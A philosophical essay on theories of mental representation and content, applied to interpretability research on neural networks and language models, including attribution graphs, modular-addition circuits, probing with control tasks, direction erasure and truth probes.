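One reply is that only some inferences fix meaning, perhaps the one from "dog" to "animal" but not the one from "dog" to "barks". W. V. Quine had argued that there is no principled distinction between sentences true because of what words mean and sentences true because of facts about the world. Fodor and Lepore relied on this to argue that if some inferences matter, there is no good reason to leave out the rest. This is a serious problem for a word like "dog", though less so for "and". Still, the lack of a sharp line doesn't mean that every inference matters equally, just as the lack of an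 exact number of hairs that separates bald people from others doesn't mean that everyone is bald.

Others accept that Ann and Ben differ but say that their contents are similar enough for them to communicate and for psychologists to generalise about them. Fodor and Lepore answered that this presupposes what it tries to explain, because counting the inferences Ann and Ben share requires assuming that they both mean the same by "animal". In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a way to avoid this problem for neural networks. They compared the distances between activations in one network with the corresponding distances in another, which doesn't require matching up the units, and found close agreement among networks that had learned to classify colours. This shows that different networks can have measurably similar internal arrangements, but it doesn't settle whether their contents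 are similar, for the reason Landau and Keren gave about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Block's second factor gives another answer, since Ann and Ben both refer to dogs even if they reason about them differently. That seems right, but then something other than inferential role explains what they share, and it may well be a tracking relation.

### The robot's controller

The robot's dial meets Suárez's conditions when the engineer watches it. The dial leads her to think about where the robot is, and she can infer the station from the reading. On the day of the grease, her conclusion is false, so the dial misrepresents the robot's position. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord would add that the grease is a defeater, so her inference is not justified even though she has no way of knowing about the grease.

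If she goes home, the dial has only its role inside the robot. In the original machine this role is very small, since the reading only trips the switch. Brandom would presumably say the same about the dial as he does about the parrot.

The subtracting controller gives the dial a richer role, because the same reading can send the robot forward or back depending on the setting. This is a little like drawing a conclusion from two premises. But a lift could contain the same controller, with a reading of 5 standing for the fifth floor. If only the internal role counts, the two dials have the same content, and that content can't be about stations or floors. Harman could include the track in the role, but the turning wheel also helps connect the dial to the track, so we would again have to choose between turns and stations.

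### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks for intermediate steps of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produces "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have learned from similar sentences to produce "Austin" directly.

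The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model with more readable parts and used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a path from the Dallas features to "Austin" that skips the Texas features.

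After labeling and grouping the features, the researchers intervened on them to find out whether the original model works this way. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

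The researchers then identified the model's features for California by giving it the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When the model processed the original sentence again, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which matched the substituted state even though the text still said "Dallas". Swaps with other places also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

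This is good evidence that the Texas features have a particular role. Text about Dallas activates them, and they combine with the features for capitals to produce "Austin". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect swapping in the California features to produce California's capital. The swap also counts against a loose association with Texas, because the features' effect depends on which other features they are combined with, just as what follows from a premise depends on the other premises.

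Inferring that the capital is Austin is only a small part of what "Texas" means to a person. Someone who understands the word can also infer that Texas is not a city and that a person in Texas is in the United States. The experiment shows the features being used to answer only one kind of question, so they might stand for "the state whose capital is Austin", or even for an instruction to answer "Austin" when the text asks for a capital. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in sentences about a state's largest city or its neighbours. If the California features led to "Los Angeles" and "Nevada" respectively, the case for saying that they stand for California would be much stronger. Researchers could also tell the model to suppose that Dallas is in Oklahoma and see whether the Texas features weaken.

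The experiment also doesn't establish that the step from Dallas to Texas is an inference in Brandom's sense. The researchers changed what the model said next, but didn't test whether it treats "Dallas is in Texas" as a commitment that rules out other claims. Nor does the features' role inside the model determine what they represent. They could play the same part in the calculation whether they concerned a region of North America or only the word "Texas", just as the robot and the lift could share a controller.

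It isn't clear how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. *ADAG* (2026) describes a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a question about the same capital. When the researchers steered a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" was 52.7 percent, compared with about 96 percent when they steered several unrelated groups. "Oklahoma", perhaps the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1 percent. When they instead steered a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 percent. So Llama also seems to use separate states for the place and for the request for a capital. But "Austin" remained the most likely answer after the first intervention, which suggests that the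 "Dallas Texas" group didn't include everything that leads the model to "Austin".

If holism were true, Claude's Texas features and Llama's could not have the same content, since the two models surely differ in many of their other inferences about Texas. Yet the features play similar parts in answering this question, which helps explain why both models output "Austin". A defender of inferential role semantics can reasonably treat this similarity as a partial overlap in content, but would need evidence from many more kinds of question to say how large the overlap is.

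## Is content only the theorist's description of a mechanism?

The same controller could run a robot that stops at stations or a lift that stops at floors, because it only subtracts one number from another. Frances Egan thinks we can explain how either machine works by describing the subtraction and the machine's surroundings. An engineer may find it useful to add that a reading of 7 represents station 7, but in her view no special relation between the reading and the station makes this true. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan also denies that content is essential to a mental state, so a state of the same kind could have had different content or none.

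### Theory and gloss

One of Egan's main examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. According to Marr, the visual system starts with the light intensity at each point of an image. It blurs the image slightly to remove noise, then computes a quantity that passes through zero where the intensity changes most steeply. Mathematicians call the whole operation the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Steep changes often mark the edges of objects, so vision scientists say that the cells responding to them represent edges.

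Egan counts most of this as the "theory proper". It includes the mathematical function, the steps and structures that compute it, and facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as the correlation between the cells' activity and edges. She argues that these are enough to explain why computing the function helps an animal see. She calls the statement that the cells represent edges a gloss, or informal description. It connects the mathematics with the ability scientists set out to explain, which they describe from the start in terms of what the animal sees or knows. A gloss can also guide research before anyone has worked out a theory.

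She remains a realist about vehicles and compares them to genes, which biologists identify by grouping chemical structures according to the proteins they help produce. Populations of neurons would play the same causal roles if no scientist had interpreted them, so she rejects the view that representations are useful fictions. She also keeps what she calls mathematical content, the numbers a theorist assigns to vehicles to describe what they compute. She assigns only "cognitive content", such as edges or stations, to the gloss.

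### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett had already tied content to usefulness, mainly in prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits may still predict that it will protect its queen. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he added that such predictions work because there is a real pattern in the behaviour. A being that calculated the motion of every particle might predict the same move, but it would miss what this computer has in common with others that protect their queens using different circuits. Dennett also accepted that two people might describe a pattern differently, each with some errors, and that there might be no further fact about who was right.

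Dennett can attribute a belief without finding a particular inner state for it, but on Egan's account a theory posits representations only if it identifies vehicles, which are states with causal roles, and assigns them contents. Many psychologists describe perception as Bayesian inference, in which the brain combines expectations with new evidence according to the laws of probability. Egan thinks their models aren't committed to representations unless they specify the states and processes that carry out the inference. By Dennett's standard, a language model that reliably answers questions about capitals might have beliefs about them even if no one had looked inside it. Egan would need experiments like the one on the Texas features before accepting claims about its internal representations.

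### Doing without representation

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued that basic kinds of cognition, such as perceiving and reaching, involve no content. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they are not true or false of its age, and Hutto and Myin think that a state with the biological function of responding to such correlations wouldn't be true or false either. Philosophers who doubt the need for representation often discuss the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning arms rise and partly close a valve, which slows the engine. We can describe this with equations relating the angle of the arms to the engine's speed, without mentioning representation. William Bechtel and others nevertheless think that the angle represents the speed.

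Egan agrees that nobody has explained content in purely natural terms, but thinks scientists can still attribute it in the gloss. Some critics doubt that this position is stable. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if deflationists are right, some cognition has no content, just as Hutto and Myin hold. Neander, in *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist*, suspects that such a view, when pressed, will become dualism, eliminativism or naturalism. These critics have a point, since Egan's theory proper includes no more cognitive content than Hutto and Myin allow. She adds an account of why scientists find it useful to talk about content anyway.

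Content may be too useful to leave out of the theory. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something, such as the start of a cue, and provisionally treat the activity as representing that thing. They don't start with a list of vehicles, and they may later decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's firing and not its rate, or a whole population of cells. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the correlation belongs to the theory, but that a provisional content can help scientists find a vehicle without being essential to it. This is a good reply as long as the causal facts eventually settle what the vehicles are. If researchers with different interests would always divide the same brain differently, that would count against realism about vehicles too.

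### Success and error

According to Egan, the causal story already explains why a frog's tongue hits or misses a fly, and the theorist's gloss classifies the cases as successes or mistakes. Whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone explaining the frog's place in its environment may interpret its state as "fly", while someone explaining how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing".

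This is harder to accept about people. The man who missed his train was wrong about the time, whatever anyone wanted to explain about him. Egan answers by comparing belief ascription to measurement (discussed in Orlandi 2026, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*). We use the number 20 to specify a room's temperature without supposing that the room has a numerical property, and in the same way we use the sentence "it's raining" to specify someone's belief. Orlandi replies that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems much more arbitrary than the choice of which belief to ascribe. A realist can also explain why "it's raining" picks out the state that leads someone to take an umbrella by saying that this state represents rain.

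Shea responds to Egan that causal facts fix content, whatever the theorist's interests. Suppose a rat's place cell fires at a spot with a black dot on the floor. The cell correlates with both the place and the dot, but it represents the place, because setting off in a certain direction got the rat to food because of where it was, and the dot made no difference. Likewise, the frog's internal state doesn't represent a fly as black, because the fly's being black doesn't help the frog survive. Shea admits that causal facts may not settle whether the state represents "fly" or "flying nutritious object". He also argues that correlations alone can't explain why some outcomes count as successes, whereas a history of selection or learning can.

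These facts are objective, but a scientist who wants to know how the frog's eye works today may not care how the reflex evolved. Shea's account is more convincing when we want to explain why an animal's behaviour succeeds, because that explanation requires a standard of success. But it doesn't show that ascribing content is useful only for explaining success.

Egan doesn't accept every gloss. A theorist could interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index only if those states tracked the market, which would require a causal connection with share prices. Orlandi thinks that facts about the mechanism and its environment can settle more about content than Egan allows, and that our failure to specify a content exactly doesn't show that the content depends on our interests.

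Neural networks raise the question of error again, because tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier label a panda a gibbon. In an earlier version of his criticism of Egan, Facchin argued that mathematical content alone can't explain such mistakes. That seems right, but Egan could add that the patterns the network relies on correlate with gibbons in ordinary photographs but not in the altered ones.

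In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that a system can't behave intelligently without states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are far too many possible inputs to memorise. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible pictures of that size. Poldrack takes this argument to support realism about representation. Egan could accept that a system needs such states and still deny that their correspondence with the world determines a single content.

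### Which function does a mechanism compute?

Egan's view depends on mathematical content having fewer problems than cognitive content. Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical content is neither determinate nor explained in natural terms. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, illustrates this kind of indeterminacy with an electronic gate whose output voltage is low if both its inputs are low and high otherwise. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes AND if low voltage does, because the output is low only when both inputs are.

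Shagrir imagines connecting the gate to an arm with two touch sensors. If touch produces high voltage, the arm moves when something touches either sensor. If touch produces low voltage, the arm moves only when something touches both. He thinks that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant differences are causal, since they concern how the device responds to different voltages. She is right that we can predict the arm's movements without mentioning representation. But the causal facts don't settle whether the gate computes OR or AND. In the first set-up, the arm stays still exactly when nothing touches the left sensor and nothing touches the right. If we let "true" stand for no touch and no movement, the gate computes AND. So part of the mathematical content looks like a gloss too. Egan may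 not mind, because she says in her summary that there is little point in asking whether states in the motor system really represent particular vectors.

Kirchhoff, in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, objects that the mathematics isn't literally true of the brain. The Laplacian of a Gaussian applies to a continuous, noise-free image of infinite extent, which no group of neurons could process. Physicists likewise use the ideal gas law without believing that gas molecules exert no forces on one another. In the discussion that follows, Egan asks whether a pocket calculator adds. She thinks all it takes for a physical system to compute a function is for its causal organisation to map onto that function over a sufficient range of inputs. Kirchhoff insists that it must also be true that the system computes the function. But he doesn't say what more would make it true, so Egan's position is stronger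 in this exchange.

### What "station" adds to the dial

For the robot, the theory proper would cover how the wheel, dial and switch work, and the fact that one turn moves the robot one station unless the wheel slips. These facts, together with the slip, explain why the robot stopped short on the day of the grease. A mechanic repairing the gears may prefer to interpret the dial's reading as a number of turns, and the operator will prefer to interpret it as a number of stations, so whether the dial was wrong depends on whose gloss we use.

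Saying that the reading means "station 7" does seem to add something to the bare facts, which are that the dial read 7 and the robot was at station 6. Those facts show only that the two didn't match, while the added description implies that the error was in the dial, not the robot. Egan would presumably explain this by the operator's purposes. That explanation is less natural for the robot that learned to reach its charger, since it would go on recharging without an operator, and Shea can appeal to the robot's own history.

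### Adding on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small network with one attention layer that had learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised the answers to those pairs and only much later began to get the others right.

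To see how it adds, imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. Then 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 20 at 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, where 7 lies. The network turns each number *a* into cos *wa* and sin *wa*, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. It then combines the results according to the identities

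cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

Each possible answer *c* gets a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer. But with a spacing of 3.19 degrees, the right answer, 7, would score 1 and 8 would score 0.998. So the network uses five circles, with frequencies *w* that are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 8 would score about −2. Removing these five frequencies left the network no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

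The example fits Egan's view well. The equations describe the vehicles and how the network combines them, and the interventions support the equations. "Angle" is a convenient word for the way the sines and cosines vary together. The network's task involves nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, so there is no distal content to explain. For the same reason, the example is a poor test of her claims about frogs and edges.

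It is less clear what calling the states "numbers" adds. Suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by 14 modulo 113, so that 1 becomes 14 and 2 becomes 28. Addition still works, because 14*a* + 14*b* = 14(*a* + *b*). The way the states combine fits all 112 such labellings, including the ordinary one. We can choose the ordinary one by looking at which input symbol causes which state, but the researchers decided which symbol stood for 1.

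Calling an answer wrong also takes more than a description of the mechanism. While the network had only memorised the training pairs, it got most other sums wrong, but it perfectly computed the function defined by the answers it gave. Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about what makes a person's past calculations cases of addition. Shea could say that training made addition the network's task, but the network received feedback only on the training pairs, which it already got right. Its wrong answers seem to count as mistakes because the researchers were interested in addition, as Egan would expect.

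### The same sums by other means

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in a different way, by averaging the positions of the two numbers. They called this the pizza algorithm and the method above the clock algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and that of 8 and 10 in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and 3 and 9 are on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the sum. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which lies on every such line and therefore doesn't identify the sum.

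In general, adding the two positions gives

cos *wa* + cos *wb* = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2),

and the sines behave in the same way, with sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) as the last factor. The factor containing *a* − *b* shrinks towards zero as the numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart because the score of the right answer depends on the distance between *a* and *b* in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm.

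Both kinds of network add numbers and place them on circles, so we can't tell from the label "number" or "angle" which algorithm a network uses. For that, we have to describe how it combines its vehicles, and Egan includes this description in the theory proper. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and think researchers should judge a division by how well it serves their goals. If they are right, Mace and Roskies's worry about vehicles applies to networks as well as brains.

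In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found a related code in three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly along a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 37 and 47 share a position. To add 37 and 48 on this circle, a model can combine seven tenths of a turn with eight tenths. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at the position for a last digit of 5. The model needs the other parts of the code to get 85 rather than 75 or 95. Replacing activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of their effect on the answer, though Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't establish exactly how the models combine the helical codes for two numbers into the code for their sum.

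The circle of ten presumably reflects the fact that people write numbers in base 10. Egan points out that we can say a device adds without specifying a base. A model trained on text with numbers in base 8 might have a circle of eight and still compute the same sums. Calling the states of both models "numbers" would identify what they have in common, but we would need the geometry to explain how each one adds.

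## What can probes and interventions show?

In the work on modular addition, researchers had equations for the whole calculation. They usually have much less evidence, often only a probe and an intervention. How much they can learn from these depends partly on what they mean by "represents".

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels in how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge which way most of them are drifting. At Level 1, any state in her nervous system that varies statistically with the drift represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be usable, either by bearing on her task or by coming in a format that later stages could read. Her retina, for example, carries information about the identity of every object she sees, but extracting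 it takes much more processing. At Level 3, something downstream must use the state. Neuroscientists have changed monkeys' decisions in similar tasks by intervening on a brain area called MT, and these results are a large part of the case that MT represents motion.

Each level suits different questions. A researcher who wants to know how much of an input survives at some layer of a network needs only Level 1. Level 2 helps to explain how a system could do something, and Level 3 helps to explain how it actually does it. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has a state that does almost nothing yet, and a researcher studying how she learns the language would miss that state if they looked only for states in use. People may also claim less in print than they believe. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked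 visitors to their poster which level they used in their thinking and which in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse.

The prism glasses example showed that Level 1 cannot identify misrepresentation. The disjunction problem shows this too. Many people see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, its activity would carry the information that there is a face or an outlet, so none of its responses would count as an error. Information depends on how states and conditions correlate over many cases, so it cannot by itself identify an error in a single case.

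At Level 2, a researcher can suppose that the area's task is to find other people, which would make its response to an outlet a mistake. But that task is her hypothesis, and nothing at Level 2 can settle a dispute with someone who proposes a different one. At Level 3, she starts from a particular failure, such as a robot hand closing on nothing, and looks for the state that had the same effect it would have had if an object had been there. This may still leave open what the state represents, as it did with the frog.

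### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar requirements into experiments on language models. She imagines that BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher needs to know what it would be for an activation to represent a word's part of speech, and to get it wrong. Harding proposes three criteria:

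1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition, and she lets the researcher stipulate the task.

The information criterion calls for a probe. Activations meet it if someone can train a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss, a measure of error, stays below some threshold on inputs that were not in its training set. The justification comes from information theory. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

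*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty left once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss is never lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so a low loss guarantees that there is information. Suppose half the words in a set are nouns, which makes *H*(*Z*) 1 bit. A probe that is always 90 percent confident, and right 90 percent of the time, has an average loss of about 0.47 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits about whether a word is a noun.

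To test for use, the researcher has to remove this information and see whether the model gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the later layers. An intervention *a* must make every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in less certain about the property:

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)).

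An intervention meant to remove information about one property must also leave the outputs of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using that information. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might assign "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 percent each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but we would learn nothing about whether it uses information about singular and plural.

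Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activation. Suppose "waltzes" is a noun in a sentence, but a probe gives it only a 20 percent chance of being one. Harding measures this error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. The researcher changes the activation until the probe gives 90 percent, which cuts the divergence to about 0.15 bits, and again tries to leave other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

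No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two criteria but rejects the third, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A separate criterion may be unnecessary, since a system that relies on imperfect information will sometimes go wrong anyway. Harding's correction is still valuable as an experiment because it can show that a particular state caused a particular mistake.

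A bystander can apply Harding's test to the robot on the day of the grease, once the dial is one step ahead of the station. If the bystander turns the dial back by one, the robot correctly goes on to station 7. This improves its performance, so by Harding's test the dial had misrepresented the station. But turning the dial back also makes it wrong about the number of turns, so the intervention doesn't change only what the dial indicates about the station. Harding allows that when researchers cannot separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents. Here the robot did better while the dial became less accurate about turns, which supports the view that the dial represents stations. This depends on stipulating that the robot's task is to reach stations. If its task were to make exactly seven turns, the bystander would have made a correct reading wrong.

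### A probe can learn the answers itself

According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a strong form of the assumption behind probing is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that this is tempting because, if representing something is just carrying information about it, a successful probe is all the evidence we need. The paper's main example is a probe for board positions in a network trained on Othello moves.

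But a state can easily carry information. A network's layers can rearrange the information a text carries about its words but can't add to it, so the raw text carries at least as much information about parts of speech as any activation does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that an activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

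There is also a danger that the probe does the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call this a control task, and define

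selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether a noun names an animal. The researcher then labels each noun by coin toss and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. If the second probe reaches 85 percent, the selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) is only 5 points. The second probe has in effect memorized which nouns got heads, so the original probe could have memorized which nouns name animals in the same way. The activations would then need to contain only the identity of the word, and the fact that horses are animals would be in the probe.

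Hewitt and Liang found similar figures when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26. The two probes differed clearly only on the control task, which used the random labels. Measuring selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26).

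Low selectivity doesn't prove that the activations lack the property, since a probe that could have memorised the answers may not have needed to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. If a probe could learn random labels alone, it should succeed whatever activations it receives, but its success may depend on how clearly the activations distinguish one word from another.

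Even a selective probe doesn't establish which property it has detected. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that researchers specify a concept by choosing examples of it, but any set of examples fits more than one concept. An image classifier that seems to detect aeroplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. More varied examples, such as aeroplanes without bars and tubes that aren't aeroplanes, help researchers rule out alternatives, but only the ones they think of.

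### Erasing a direction

To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers often erase the probe's direction. If *w* is a list of numbers of length 1 that points in this direction, the erased activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*.

For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), their dot product is 3. Subtracting 3 times *w* from *h* leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with *w* is 0, so the original probe gives the same output for every activation edited this way. Researchers commonly take a large drop in the model's performance after this edit as evidence that the model needed the information, and no drop as evidence that it didn't.

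Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose, for example, that an activation stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first copy and does not change if it reads the second. In both cases the model may need *y*, and *y* is still available after the erasure.

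Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, erased the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case he checked. In one network, the erasure reduced the network's accuracy on the bracket task by nearly a third, but the new probe still scored 100 percent.

Jiang then used an older method that erases one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. On one task, one of these models had lost only 0.02 percent when Jiang erased a single direction, but it lost almost all its accuracy when he erased them all. His work is a preprint on small models, but anyone who erases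 a direction can repeat the check by training one more probe.

In all the pretrained models Jiang studied, probes worked best several layers after the layer where erasure did the most damage. This gap is a reason not to infer the order of processing from probe accuracy. Researchers once used probes to argue that BERT handles surface features in its early layers, then syntax, then meaning, though Jiang did not study BERT.

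Suppose the researcher with the animal probe erases its direction and the model performs its task exactly as well as before. With a selectivity of 5 points, she has only weak evidence that the activations encode more than the noun's identity, and she has no evidence that the model uses the information. She has not shown that the model represents animals, but she can't yet conclude that it doesn't. She should first train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe also reaches 90 percent, the erasure left the information in place and the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses it. If no linear probe beats chance, she has fairly good evidence that the model doesn't need this information, in a linear form, at that layer for that task. The model might still use a non-linear code, since non-linear probes can sometimes recover information that linear probes can't after repeated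 erasure. It might also have a back-up mechanism in a later layer.

### Activations outside their normal range

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the information the intervention targets. Harding warns that an intervention may push an activation so far from its usual values that the model behaves strangely, and that the effect may grow with each later layer.

Suppose a model stores whether a noun is singular or plural along one direction, with a value of 2 for singular and 4 for plural, and a later layer treats anything above 3 as plural. Erasing the direction sets every value to 0. Because 0 is further from 3 than any normal value, the model will treat every noun as strongly singular rather than being undecided, and it will make mistakes only with plurals. Other parts of the network may also produce errors because they never received a 0 in training. Setting every value to the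 average, 3, removes the same information and keeps the activation closer to normal.

Random controls help catch such cases. If pushing an activation equally far in random directions does as much damage, the damage is weak evidence about the property. Researchers can also copy in an activation from a different input (an interchange intervention), which at least guarantees that the model can produce it. Harding objects that we then have to assume that the copied activation represents its own input correctly.

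An intervention may produce the expected output by an unexpected route. Jiang cites work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who found that changing activations can switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The output then changes as if the researchers had altered the feature they were targeting.

### Looking for true and false

Truth is a hard test of the misrepresentation criterion. When a language model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may be misrepresenting the fact, or it may represent the fact correctly but imitate people who make this mistake. If its activations had a direction for "true", a probe might distinguish these cases.

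Suppose a probe outputs "true" for the sentence about Sydney. Either the model misrepresents the sentence as true or the probe misreads the model. The probe's accuracy can't settle which, because its designers trained and scored it on whether sentences are true, not on whether the model represents them as true. If the model represents some of the test sentences incorrectly, a perfect score would be a reason to suspect that the probe misreads it.

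The early probes drew a lot of attention. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a small network on activations for sentences labelled true or false and tested it on topics that were not in its training set. Its accuracy was between 71 and 83 percent, depending on the model. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. They completed each question with "yes" and with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that made this quantity small:

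(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to both.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes that did well on plain statements did badly on their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that the method of Burns and colleagues might find some property other than truth. For example, when the question is whether people use only ten percent of their brains, a probe for truth might give "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9, while a probe for what most people believe might give 0.9 and 0.1. Both probes have a loss of 0.01, so training does not favour the probe for truth.

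In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for the trouble with "not". They found that true and false statements differ along two directions, one of which reverses when the statement is negative. In a simplified version, true plain statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), while true negative statements lie at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). A probe trained on plain statements might add the two numbers, which gives 3 for true and −3 for false. On negative statements, the sum is −1 for true and 1 for false, so the probe gets every one wrong. A probe trained on both kinds can learn to use only the first number, which separates true from false in all four cases. Their own classifier separated true from false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

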